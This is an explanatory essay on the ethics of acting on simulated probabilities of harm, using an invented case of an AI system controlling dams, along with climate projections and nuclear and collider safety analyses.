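# Moral responsibility for harms forecast as probabilities by simulation

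## The question and the terms it needs

Engineers and scientists often estimate how dangerous a system is by simulating it. They build a computer model of the system, run it many times under varying conditions, and count the runs that end badly. The share of such runs gives them a probability of harm before any harm has happened. This forecast raises ethical questions about what people must do in response, who must do it, and whom others may blame afterwards. Artificial intelligence has made these questions more pressing, because researchers now put probabilities on catastrophes that have never happened.

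The dam case is an invented example that illustrates the problem. An AI system would control the dams above a valley with 10,000 residents and save 20 of them a year from ordinary floods, or 200 over ten years. Before anyone switches it on, modellers simulate ten years of its operation 1,000 times. In 700 of those runs, the system causes a flood that kills all 10,000 residents. The people in charge have three options.

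| Option | What they do | Residents the system saves over ten years | Estimated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Switch the system on now | 200 | 70 percent |
| Repair | Delay it a year and fix it | 180 | 1 percent |
| Never | Leave it off for good | 0 | 0 |

Repair forgoes one year's benefit, which is why its figure is 180. The lives saved count in full in every outcome, so even a run that ends in the great flood counts as saving 200. This keeps the arithmetic short, but it is unrealistic, because someone rescued in the second year may drown with everyone else in the sixth, and it makes the system look better than it is.

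Few people would hesitate between Release and Repair, but the case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether anyone must act on a harm that so far exists only as model output. A defender of Release could point out that nobody has drowned and that the flood has happened only in a simulation. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks it is neither rational nor morally defensible to ignore every early sign of danger that falls short of full scientific proof. That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight a given sign should carry.

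If they must act, how does the size of the probability change what they have to do? Repair still leaves each resident with a 1 in 100 chance of dying in the catastrophe, so it is not as safe as it may appear. Hansson reports that the usual proposals for a "limit of concern", the level below which a lethal risk needs no attention, are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. Each resident's risk under Repair is 100 times that last figure.

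A further question is who is to blame afterwards. This question is familiar when the officials choose Release and the valley floods, but less so when they choose Release and nothing happens, as in 300 of the runs. Answering one of the three questions does not settle the others. For example, an official may have had a duty to delay the system and failed in it, yet deserve no blame because a colleague hid the simulation from her.

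### Five things "risk" can mean

Some of the confusion in arguments about such cases comes from the word "risk". Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, lists five common meanings of the word and uses smoking to explain them. All five are useful in the dam case.

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk for smokers, and the great flood is a risk for the valley.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk, and the AI system is a risk.
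3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50 percent. The risk of the flood under Release is 70 percent.
4. The statistical expectation value of such an event, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of how bad it is. If deaths are the measure, the risk of the great flood is 7,000 under Release (0.7 × 10,000) and 100 under Repair.
5. The fact that someone decides under known probabilities, as in the phrase "decision under risk".

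The fourth meaning is the standard one among professional risk analysts, some of whom accept no other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), it entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, and such technical definitions have had almost no effect on how people outside the profession use the word.

All five meanings are legitimate, but an argument goes wrong when its premise uses one and its conclusion needs another. A defender of Release might observe that the repaired system "still carries a risk", which is true in the first sense, and therefore treat the two options as equivalent. But in the third sense, one risk is seventy times the other. Similarly, if an analyst reports that Release has "a risk of 7,000 deaths", a newspaper reader might picture 3,000 survivors. Each run of the simulation contains either 10,000 flood deaths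 or none, and 7,000 is an average over possible futures, only one of which will happen.

A third slip, which is harder to notice, is to move from the third sense of "risk" to the fifth, as in "The risk is 70 percent, so we know the risk, so this is a decision under risk, and the standard methods apply." This reasoning fails because we can have a number without knowing that it is correct.

### Known probabilities, unknown ones, and whose they are

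Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally given one's aims, distinguishes risk from uncertainty by whether the probabilities are known. The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction in 1921, using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. *Risk and Responsibility* (van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist 2013) sets out the scale that decision theorists now use. A chooser faces risk if she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, uncertainty if she knows the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities, and ignorance if she does not know what the outcomes might be. Writers on policy often use "deep uncertainty" for the far end of this scale, where informed people cannot settle on the probabilities, the right model, or a complete list of what could go wrong.

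Strictly, hardly anything outside a casino counts as risk on this definition. Fair dice and coins qualify because the textbook stipulates that they are fair. Hansson argues that everywhere else, people who say they are deciding "under risk" have chosen to simplify by treating an estimate as if it were known. This can be sensible when engineers have long, well-documented experience with a component and treat its failure rate as known. For a new type of component, they have only expert estimates, which need constant revision. An AI system that has never controlled a dam is surely more like the new component. Hansson adds that for people who are not experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. A resident who distrusts the 70 percent figure therefore need not be irrational.

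A probability is a number from 0 (it cannot happen) to 1 (it is certain to happen), and philosophers disagree about what the number measures. On the subjective view, it measures credence, which is how confident a person is, or should be given her evidence, that something will happen. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, give the example of a woman who believes to degree 1/3 that it will rain tomorrow, and so to degree 2/3 that it won't. On the objective view, a probability is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone knows or believes. This is called objective chance, and the most common way to explain it is as a frequency. For example, the probability that a man over 60 has diabetes is the share of men over 60 who have it.

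The frequency reading has a well-known difficulty with events that happen once. Placani and Broadhead quote the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who thought that a statement about the probability of a single case has meaning only by reference to a long series of similar cases. The valley has only one next decade, but the modellers have a different kind of series, 1,000 runs of a model. The share of those runs that end in the flood is a model probability, which is a fact about the model, given its assumptions.

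"The probability" of the flood can therefore mean three different things. The model probability is 0.7, which anyone can check by counting the runs that produce a flood. A resident who suspects the modellers of exaggeration may accept that count and still have a credence of 0.4. The objective chance of the flood, if there is such a thing, may differ from both. When people ask whether "the probability" obliges anyone to act, they usually mean the credence a reasonable person would have after seeing the simulation. Whether that credence should be 0.7 depends on how good the model is.

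### Imposing a risk and failing to prevent one

Hansson's five meanings of "risk" are all nouns. He thinks this hides the fact that risks do not merely exist but are "taken, run, or imposed". Gambling with one's own life to get rich is morally different from gambling with somebody else's, even if the probability is the same. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, however, utilitarian theory treats exposing oneself to a serious danger for some gain as morally equivalent to exposing someone else to it for the same gain.

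Whoever chooses Release imposes a risk, meaning that they act in a way that raises other people's probability of harm. Nothing in the case suggests that the residents have agreed to it. Choosing Never imposes no risk, but over ten years 200 residents whom the system would have saved will drown in ordinary floods, and the officials who left it off will have failed to prevent those deaths. Choosing Repair does some of both. It leaves 20 people to drown during the year of delay and then imposes a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on everybody.

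Many people feel that imposing a danger is worse than failing to remove one of the same size, but even if they are right, failing to prevent harm can be a serious wrong. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist use the example of an earthquake that kills thousands in a crowded region. It makes no sense to hold anyone responsible for the earthquake, but it can make sense to hold people responsible for the lack of a warning system or for buildings that could not withstand the shock, and so for some of the deaths. As technology brings more natural dangers under human control, blaming nature becomes a weaker excuse. An authority that had a safe, working device for controlling floods and did not use it would have to answer for the people who drowned.

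### Duties beforehand and blame afterwards

Like "risk", "responsible" has several meanings. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist distinguish nine. Four are descriptive: being the cause of something, having a role, having authority, and having the capacity to act responsibly. The other five are normative, and are either forward-looking or backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility includes the duty to make sure that something happens or doesn't happen, such as a train driver's responsibility for the passengers' safety, and the virtue of being a responsible person. Backward-looking responsibility is being open to blame, or to a demand for an account or for compensation, over what one did or failed to do.

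Before the flood, the question is who must check the simulation, delay the system or warn the valley, and afterwards it is who deserves blame and who pays. Someone may also say after the flood that "the AI system was responsible", which would be true in the causal sense. Placani and Broadhead give the example of a tree branch that breaks a window, where nobody concludes that the branch did wrong. The causal statement doesn't settle whether an AI system is more like the branch or more like a person.

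Philosophers commonly name five conditions for blame, according to van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist's summary. The person must have the capacity to act responsibly, have played some causal part in the outcome, have done something wrong, have acted without compulsion, and have known, or been in a position to know, what might result. Philosophers disagree a good deal about the exact content of these conditions, and some treat them as reasons that count towards blame rather than as a strict checklist.

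A forecast does much to meet the knowledge condition, because an official who has read that 700 of 1,000 runs end in a flood cannot say afterwards that the danger never occurred to her. It does much less to meet the condition of wrongdoing, because people constantly impose risks on each other, by driving for instance, and mostly do no wrong. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist name two circumstances in which exposing others to a risk is wrong. An agent is reckless if she knows that the risk is unacceptable and goes ahead, and negligent if she is unaware of an unacceptable risk that she could and should have known about. Both definitions depend on which risks are unacceptable, and deciding that requires a moral theory.

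### Why moral theory came late to risk

The classical theories help less here than one might expect, because philosophers mostly worked them out for acts with known outcomes. Hansson complains that ethics "still lives in a Newtonian world", in which what an action will bring about is both fixed and knowable. Philosophers focused on known outcomes because they were used to dividing the work between ethics and decision theory. Ethics would assign a value to each definite outcome, and decision theory would combine those values with probabilities to determine what to do. For example, if ethics supplies values for outcomes X and Y, decision theory supplies the value of a 50 percent chance of each.

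The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example against this arrangement. One person throws a brick from a high building onto somebody below, and another throws one without checking whether anybody is there. Both acts are wrong, but the wrongness of the second can't be calculated by multiplying that of the first by a probability, because the throwers differ in what they intended and what they knew. In the same way, opening the sluices in order to drown the valley is a different act from switching on a system that will probably drown it. Hansson concludes that a moral judgement needs more information than probabilities and the values of outcomes.

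Five approaches to ethics matter for the dam case.

Utilitarians judge an act by the total good and harm it does to everyone affected. Most handle risk by weighting each outcome by its probability, though some hold that whether an act is right depends on what actually happens.

Kantians, the best-known duty-based or "deontological" theorists, hold that people have duties that good results do not cancel, above all the duty never to treat a person merely as a means. It is much less clear what a duty not to kill forbids when an act has a 1 percent chance of causing death than when death is certain.

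In rights-based theories, whether an act is wrong depends on the claims of the people it affects. Each resident has a right that others not kill her, but it is unsettled whether she also has a right that they not endanger her.

Contractualists ask whether everyone affected could accept the act, or the principle behind it. Their acceptance may be actual or hypothetical, but in a valley of 10,000 people it will nearly always have to be hypothetical.

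Virtue ethicists start from character. They ask what a prudent, honest and caring person would do with the forecast, and what indifference to it reveals about someone.

An official may not know which of these approaches is right. van de Poel (2025) calls this moral uncertainty and says that decisions about risk involve it in addition to uncertainty about effects. For example, should a government aim at the greatest good for the greatest number, or should it also give weight to individual rights and liberties, and if so, how much? *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* similarly distinguishes outcome, epistemic and moral uncertainty. In the dam case, the official does not know whether the flood will come, whether 70 percent is the right number, or whether a 70 percent probability, if correct, rules out Release entirely or only counts heavily against it.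 Better modelling can reduce her doubt about the number, but it cannot resolve this last question.

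## What a simulated 70 percent means and how far to trust it

The modellers in the dam case got their 70 percent by counting the simulated runs in which the valley flooded, and that count depended on choices they made before the first run. To simulate ten years of operation, they needed a value for everything that might matter, including how much rain fell upstream, how fast the gates opened, how often a sensor failed, and how the AI system reacted to a reading it had never encountered before. They knew few of these values exactly, so for each one they chose a probability distribution, which is a rule that makes some values more likely than others. A computer drew one value from each distribution, simulated ten years with those values, recorded whether the valley flooded, and started again with new draws. Statisticians call this the Monte Carlo method.

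The randomness in the answer therefore comes from the modellers. *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (Stark, 2022) illustrates this with the statistician David Freedman's joke that nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat unless somebody has put one in. If a model takes in rates and gives out a probability, somebody must have assumed that something happens at random.

A toy version of the dam model shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that the great flood requires three things to happen in order:

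1. Within the ten years, the system meets a storm unlike any in its training data (probability 0.95).
2. Given such a storm, it holds back too much water (0.90).
3. Given that mistake, the human operators fail to take over in time (0.82).

The probability of the flood is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.82, or about 0.70. Suppose a second team assigns 0.70 to each of the same three steps. Those estimates are still pessimistic, but their product is only 0.34. The teams disagree only about how likely each step is, yet the first forecasts a probable catastrophe and the second an improbable one. Both forecasts may also be too low, because they cover a single route to the flood and there may be others that neither team thought of.

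The usual margin of error doesn't reflect any of this, because it measures only the random variation between runs. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. Doubling that gives the conventional 95 percent margin of roughly 3 points either way. The second team's margin is about the same size, so both teams can honestly report a margin of 3 points even though their estimates are 36 points apart. Running the first team's model 100,000 times would shrink its margin to 0.3 points but wouldn't improve its assumptions.

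### Three ways to read the number

The 70 percent could be the share of runs that end in the flood, or the credence a reasonable person would have after seeing those runs. It could also be a forecast frequency, meaning that when modellers like these give an event a 70 percent chance, it happens about 70 percent of the time.

Inferring a forecast frequency from the share of runs requires a track record. Weather forecasters have one because they can compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day. Without that comparison, the inference can be badly wrong. In *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, Katzav, Thompson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who runs a weather model five times and finds no rain at a certain place at 4 p.m. ten days ahead. She announces a 0 percent chance of rain, and the organiser of an outdoor event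 makes no plans for wet weather. But forecasts that far ahead are known to be unreliable, so nobody was entitled to be certain it would stay dry.

A forecast frequency can be adopted as a credence only if the present case resembles the ones on the record and nobody knows anything further that bears on it. If an engineer knows that one of the dam's gates has rusted shut and the modellers don't, her credence should differ from theirs even if their record is excellent.

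In the dam case there is no record at all, so anyone who adopts 0.7 as their credence is going straight from the share of runs to a belief about the valley. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, argue that treating simulated frequencies as real probabilities in this way always involves a hidden judgement that the model's structure is perfect, though people can often show that it isn't. They call the hypothetical world in which simulations are perfect "model-land". Researchers are comfortable there because everything is well defined and their statistical methods are all valid. But nobody in model-land can estimate the probability of a "Big Surprise", their term for an event that matters a great deal and that the model cannot produce.

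Katzav and colleagues suggest that anyone about to make this step start with a simple test, asking whether they really believe the distribution. If the modellers attach so many caveats to their 70 percent that they wouldn't bet on it themselves, it isn't their credence, and it is hard to see why it should be anybody else's.

### Whether a simulated risk is a real risk

A defender of Release might point out that the flood has happened only in a simulation, and might even claim that a simulated risk is not real, so the residents face no risk.

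The objection is correct that the runs themselves don't endanger anybody, just as a blood test doesn't make anybody ill. But the runs are offered as evidence about what the system would do to the valley, and the objection works only if evidence of this kind can't bear on how much risk people face.

It is difficult to draw the line there, because most of the risks we treat as real are relative to somebody's evidence too. As Stark points out, anyone who knew exactly how a coin's mass was distributed and how fast it was moving and spinning could predict the result of a toss with certainty. We say 50 percent because we don't know these things. Similarly, a smoker's 50 percent risk of dying early is based on knowing that he smokes, and a doctor who had seen his scans would give another figure. If these count as real risks, we can't dismiss the risk of the flood just because it is relative to the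 evidence.

A simulation works out what follows from observations and assumptions the modellers already had, and running it adds no new observation of the world. The result can still be news to them. They may have known how each gate behaves without noticing that the system opens two of them in the wrong order after a power cut. But the result can't be better founded than the inputs. The 70 percent deserves some trust if the inputs were measurements of the river and tests of the system's software, but none if the modellers made up 0.95, 0.90 and 0.82.

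The objection still has some force for people who think that only objective chances matter, since the chance of the flood may be very different from the share of runs. The software may be entirely deterministic, so that given the weather to come, the chance of the flood is already close to 0 or 1. There may also be no precise chance. Katzav and colleagues note that some frequencies never converge. Average temperatures over tens of thousands of years, for example, keep fluctuating, and a precise probability would be a mistake where a forecast covers a period as long as the fluctuations. If only objective chances matter, the officials could have excellent reasons to think they were endangering the valley and turn out never to have endangered it.

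This position is coherent, but it helps Release less than it seems to. The officials don't know the chance, so they must rely on their best estimate of it. Suppose one of them is sure the chance is either 0 or 1, and is 70 percent confident that it is 1. Her credence in the flood is then 0.7, the same as that of a colleague who has never heard of objective chance. So although she can say the risk may not be real, she can't say it probably isn't.

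### When a model deserves trust

How much to trust the 70 percent depends on the model. The most direct test is the model's track record, but not every task allows it to build one. Thompson and Smith call a task "weather-like" if there are many opportunities to compare forecasts with outcomes, and "climate-like" if there are none on the timescale of the decision. In weather-like tasks, people can find out when their models stop giving sensible results, and can state the limitations of each forecast when they issue it. In climate-like tasks, they have to rely on expert judgement and on how well the model reproduces the past.

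The great flood is a climate-like case. Nobody will let the system run for ten years in fifty valleys to see how many of them drown. But parts of the model may be easier to test, because one that predicts great floods presumably also predicts small ones, and false alarms, and gates left open too long. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, recommend using such smaller and commoner events as a check. If the model forecasts a minor spill every month and a year's supervised trial produces none, something is wrong with it. Even a good score on minor spills leaves a gap, though, since the catastrophe might come about in a different way. (Tests of AI systems in simulated settings have the same gap.)

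When a model has no track record, people often look to other models for support. If four teams all get about 70 percent, that is better evidence than one team's result only to the extent that the teams would make different mistakes. If all four use the same software for river flow and the same guess about how quickly operators react, they will agree whether or not they are right.

The remaining worry is that a model may fit every observation so far and still fail once conditions leave the observed range. The AI system is the component the modellers understand least, and because it has never controlled a dam, they are extrapolating how it would behave.

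Running the model more often can't fix any of this. In the butterfly effect, a small error in the starting conditions grows into a large error in the forecast, and forecasters deal with it by running the model from many slightly different starting points. In what Thompson and Smith call the hawkmoth effect, the small error is in the equations, and there is no comparable remedy because nobody knows how to sample the space of possible equations. If the system is chaotic, even a slightly wrong model can give badly wrong probabilities. It is debatable how much of the dam case is chaotic in this sense. Fairly simple arithmetic describes how a reservoir fills, but it is much harder to say the same of ten years of weather or of the AI system's responses to it.

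### The UK climate projections of 2009

UKCP09, a set of UK climate projections launched in 2009, shows how these problems arise in serious work. Its makers wanted to give planners probabilities for local changes up to the year 2100, on a 25-kilometre grid. For instance, their central estimate under a medium-emissions scenario was that summer rainfall in central London would fall by 20 to 30 percent. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, reconstruct how the project arrived at such figures and conclude that these figures "do not merit trust" as a quantitative basis for decisions.

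The project started from a global climate model with hundreds of adjustable parameters. Experts chose 31 that they thought crucial and gave a plausible range for each. The project treated all values in the middle 75 percent of a range as equally probable, with the probability falling to zero towards the ends. Each run took so long that the team could complete only 297, and 280 of those used a simplified version in which the ocean has no currents and is 50 metres deep everywhere. A statistical tool called an emulator then estimated the model's output for the settings that nobody had run. To allow for flaws in the model itself, the team added a "discrepancy term" for the distance between the best version of the model and the real climate. They couldn't measure that distance for the future climate, so they measured their model's distance from 12 other climate models and used the result as a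 proxy.

Frigg and colleagues object to nearly every stage, but the proxy is the clearest problem. It works only if the 12 models differ from each other in roughly the way that they all differ from the world. But the models share errors. Limited computing power, for example, restricts how accurately they can all represent the shape of the land, so mountain ranges such as the Andes come out too smooth and too low. The UKCP09 scientists acknowledged that their method does not capture errors common to all the models, and described their estimate of the discrepancy as a lower bound. Frigg and colleagues reply that a lower bound isn't enough for someone who has to decide how high to build a flood barrier. They worry less that the distribution is too narrow than that it is in the wrong place. They compare the project to predicting Mercury's orbit with Newton's physics, where adding more Newtonian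 models would not remove the error.

They also cite a comparison of 53 versions of the simplified model with past observations of 32 climate variables. On average, the versions missed the observed averages by between 5 and 8 standard deviations, so if the model were right, the climate we have had would have been extremely unlikely. They note that such a model can still help us understand how the climate works.

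The complaint about the ranges applies to any Monte Carlo study. When modellers give equal probability to every value in a range, the result depends on how they describe the quantity, so this is not a neutral way to express ignorance. Frigg and colleagues' example is the speed at which ice falls out of clouds, which one could equally describe by how long the ice stays in them. For a simpler example, suppose the dam's modellers know only that a gate takes between one and four hours to open, and that the valley floods if it takes more than two. If they treat all opening times as equally probable, the probability of a flood is 2/3. If they instead treat all gate speeds as equally probable, from a quarter of a gate to one whole gate per hour, the probability is 1/3. The UKCP09 team tested some other distributions and found that the results changed only modestly. Frigg and colleagues reply that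 these were small variations on the original choice, and that nobody tried the kind of distribution that results from switching to an inverse quantity.

In the project's defence, an anonymous referee put it to Frigg and colleagues that the scientists were open about their assumptions, said that their probabilities were themselves uncertain, and may not have intended anyone to base decisions directly on them. The reply is that the project presented the probabilities as its major improvement for users and published worked examples that use them to guide decisions about overheating in buildings and flood management. This seems fair, because a forecaster can't both offer a number for people to act on and say, when someone questions it, that it only describes the model. The modellers in the dam case must also choose between the two.

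### Doing without a single probability

If the single number is so fragile, perhaps forecasters shouldn't give one, and Katzav and colleagues argue that climate forecasters shouldn't. They think a probability distribution for real-world outcomes needs either a record of tested forecasts or an extremely well-confirmed theory. Astronomers, for example, can use the theory of gravity to predict how a solar system will evolve and to tell how much their simplifications matter. Climate projections over many decades have neither kind of support. On this view, experts can't fill the gap, because they don't know all the hypotheses that might explain the data and so can't say how to spread probability over them. Any distribution they write down will involve bounds and weights that they know are arbitrary.

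They also describe an opposing view, closer to what climate scientists do in practice, that experts should offer their best probabilities while admitting that these are unreliable to an unknown degree. Decision-makers have well-developed methods for updating and acting on probabilities, which in some settings are also the most practical way to communicate uncertainty. The best-known example is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. In its 2013 assessment, 90 percent of the climate models' results for global temperature at the end of the century fell within a certain range, but the panel's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it. This raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from one in ten to about one in three. Thompson and Smith, who are otherwise critical of modellers,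 praise this as the sort of information that good decisions need. Katzav and colleagues are less satisfied, because the revised figure still suggests that somebody knows how unreliable the models are.

Stark makes the broadest criticism. He writes that many widely used models amount to "an elaborate means of making up numbers", and coins the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number to something and then concluding that the number must be meaningful because it is a number. He exempts models tested against reality, and he grants that a model needn't resemble the world if it predicts accurately enough for its purpose. He objects to ungrounded models that get their authority from their technical machinery. The three-step chain would be a clear example if its inputs were guesses, and running it 1,000 times on a computer would only make those guesses look more impressive.

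A forecaster can instead give a range. In the theory of imprecise probability, she represents her uncertainty with a set of distributions rather than a single one. If the two teams in the toy example are equally competent, she can say that the probability of the flood lies between 34 and 70 percent, which shows the disagreement that an average would hide. Katzav and colleagues consider this an improvement but think the main problem remains, because the range covers only the models that people have built, and the truth may lie outside it.

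They prefer to use possibility theory, which gives every outcome a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). At least one outcome must get 1, but unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1. The possibility of "A or B" is the higher of the two, so the flood and its absence can both be fully possible. Calling an outcome fully possible commits a forecaster to taking it seriously in decisions, while a lower degree means it isn't clear whether anyone should. They give the example of a 2017 study of sea-level rise, which started from the climate panel's judgement that a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 was at least 66 percent likely under high emissions. The study treated everything in that range as fully possible and gave lower degrees to the more extreme rises that other researchers had estimated, so it could include those extremes without inventing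 a small probability for them. Less formally, scientists can write "storylines", detailed pictures of particular futures that may lie beyond anything the current models produce.

For the officials in the dam case, this approach is honest but may not be very helpful. A flood is presumably a serious possibility under Release, and it might be one under Repair as well, since people can make mistakes in repairing an AI system. If both floods are fully possible, the possibilities alone don't favour Repair, although almost everybody would choose it. A forecaster could give the flood under Repair a lower degree of possibility, but she needs grounds for doing so, and these will look much like grounds for thinking it less probable. Possibility theory is most useful for stopping people from ignoring an extreme outcome. When every option has one, it is difficult to choose without some idea of how likely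 each is.

### Correcting for a flawed argument

There is a way to keep the number while taking the doubts seriously. Ord and colleagues observe that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability of the catastrophe given that the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

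The overall probability of catastrophe is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, multiplied by the probability that it is sound, plus the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability that it is flawed.

To apply this to Release, suppose that the officials give the simulation an even chance of being sound, and think that if it is unsound, the probability of the flood is 5 percent. The last figure isn't zero because showing that the simulation is flawed doesn't show that the system is safe. The result is

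0.70 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.375

so from now on Release carries a 37.5 percent probability of catastrophe, and 3,750 expected deaths from the flood instead of 7,000. The 1 percent for Repair stands as an estimate that already includes an allowance for error. If it came uncorrected from the same simulation and deserved the same doubts, it would rise to 3 percent (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), and Repair would still be far safer than Release.

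It takes only a few doubts to bring the chance of soundness down to even. Ord and colleagues break soundness down into the adequacy of the background theory, the adequacy of the model given that theory, and the correctness of the calculations. The theory of how water moves is well established, so its probability of being adequate might be 0.99. A model of how an untried AI system behaves in rare storms might get 0.53. The calculations might get 0.95, which is probably generous, as Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88 percent of spreadsheets in real-world use. The product of the three is about 0.50.

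Whether doubting the simulation lowers the estimated risk depends on what one expects if the simulation is wrong, as the following table shows for an initial estimate of 70 percent.

| Probability that the simulation is sound | Corrected risk if an unsound simulation leaves a 5 percent risk | If it leaves 70 percent | If it leaves 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63.5 percent | 70 percent | 72 percent |
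| 0.5 | 37.5 percent | 70 percent | 80 percent |
| 0.1 | 11.5 percent | 70 percent | 88 percent |

The last column applies to someone who thinks the modellers have probably overlooked other ways the system could fail. The less she trusts them, the more worried she should be. The 5 percent in the dam case is assumed for the example. In real cases this number is the hardest to find, and Ord and colleagues say we usually have very little idea what it should be.

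They designed the correction for tiny probabilities and say it makes little difference to moderate ones. This holds when the argument is very likely to be sound, as in the examples they had in mind, but a 50 percent chance of a flaw makes a large difference to a 70 percent estimate. With tiny probabilities, even a very small chance of a flaw can account for most of the corrected probability. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in its argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The corrected probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the original. If the catastrophe happened, it would be far more likely that the report was mistaken than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

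Further uncertainty can raise or lower an estimate of risk, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall, so further uncertainty tends to raise it. For the same reason, it tends to lower estimates close to 100 percent.

The chance that a risk calculation is wrong matters for public decisions about frontier science. *Probing the Improbable* describes a safety analysis for a particle collider in the United States, which put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of failing, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the safety case, though the corrected estimate was even lower. *Judicial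 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for judges who have to assess such estimates, and mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A calculation may well produce that figure, but it is hard to believe that anyone should be that confident the calculation is right.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The classic case comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. In 1946, a year after the first test, three of the project's scientists summarised the calculations in a report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They found that a self-propagating chain of reactions was unlikely to start at any air temperature,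 because the burning region would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained from the reactions.

Where the three scientists were uncertain, they made the most dangerous assumption they could and showed that the reaction would still die out. They didn't put a probability on ignition. Their method is better than multiplying guesses because the conclusion would survive many errors in the inputs. But it doesn't protect against an error in the argument itself, and they ended by calling for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

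Suppose, for illustration, that someone had read their report as putting the risk at one in a billion. Given the modest doubts in the example above, that reader should have raised the estimate to about one in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so the corrected risk would have been equivalent to about 2,300 expected deaths, rather than two or three.

Those doubts would have been reasonable. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, whose designers at the Los Alamos laboratory had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15. Ord and colleagues report that the designers understood the theory well but had left one reaction out of their model. It involved a form of lithium that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. So within a decade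 of the ignition calculation, excellent physicists who knew the stakes were high made a serious mistake in modelling a nuclear explosion, though the error happened to concern the bomb's yield.

The way to reduce such a risk is to find further arguments that don't depend on the first one. In a later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate at once. They added that a black hole that didn't evaporate would have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, and probably couldn't. They also argued that if such black holes were dangerous all the same, cosmic rays would long ago have produced similar ones and destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. For the conclusion to be false, all three arguments would have to fail. Running a single simulation of the dam 1,000 times doesn't provide independent arguments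 like these.

### Throwing the number away

An official who has followed these criticisms may conclude that the 70 percent is worthless, because nobody could test the model, the inputs were partly guesswork, and even the correction needs two more guesses. She might then ignore the study and switch the system on.

She has not managed to do without a probability, however. Release saves 200 people and puts 10,000 in danger, so if each life counts equally, it is worse than leaving the system off unless the probability of the flood is below 2 percent. She may never have thought of any such number, but she is acting as if the true figure were below it, and she has even less evidence for that than the modellers had for theirs. (Whether she is also to blame for not looking further is a separate question.)

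*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a similar answer to people who reject estimates of AI risk because the estimates lack the objective basis that engineers supposedly had before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost. The engineers who warned NASA had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Estimates in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. When a choice is unavoidable, and doing nothing is one of the options, such estimates are the best guide available.

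It can still be right to set a forecast aside. Thompson and Smith have worked with a network of humanitarian organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and where to send it. For some hazards, they expect the forecasts to contain almost no information, and they think it helps to tell the organisations to ignore them, because people can then concentrate on evidence that bears on the decision. But someone who sets a forecast aside must still rely on the rest of her evidence, which rarely supports a probability of zero. Before the official opened the study, she knew that an AI system with no experience of dams was about to take control of the ones above 10,000 people. Without positive evidence that it was safe, she had no good reason to put the probability of disaster below 2 percent.

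## Whether duty follows the evidence or the outcome

Suppose the official ignores the study and chooses Release, and the valley stays dry for ten years. At the corrected estimate of a 37.5 percent chance of flooding, this is the more likely result. Most people would still say she should not have chosen Release, but it is less obvious why she shouldn't have. One possible explanation is that her evidence made a flood far too likely, whatever she expected and whatever happened. The reason can't be that a flood was coming, because none was. If the reason were that she expected a flood, a more complacent official could have made the same choice and done nothing wrong.

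Each of these answers corresponds to a general view about what people ought to do.

- On the fact-relative view, which philosophers usually call objectivism, a person ought to take whichever option is in fact best, even if she has no way of knowing which one that is.
- On the belief-relative view, or subjectivism, she ought to take the option she believes is best.
- On the evidence-relative view, or prospectivism, she ought to take the option that her available evidence supports, even if she has ignored that evidence.

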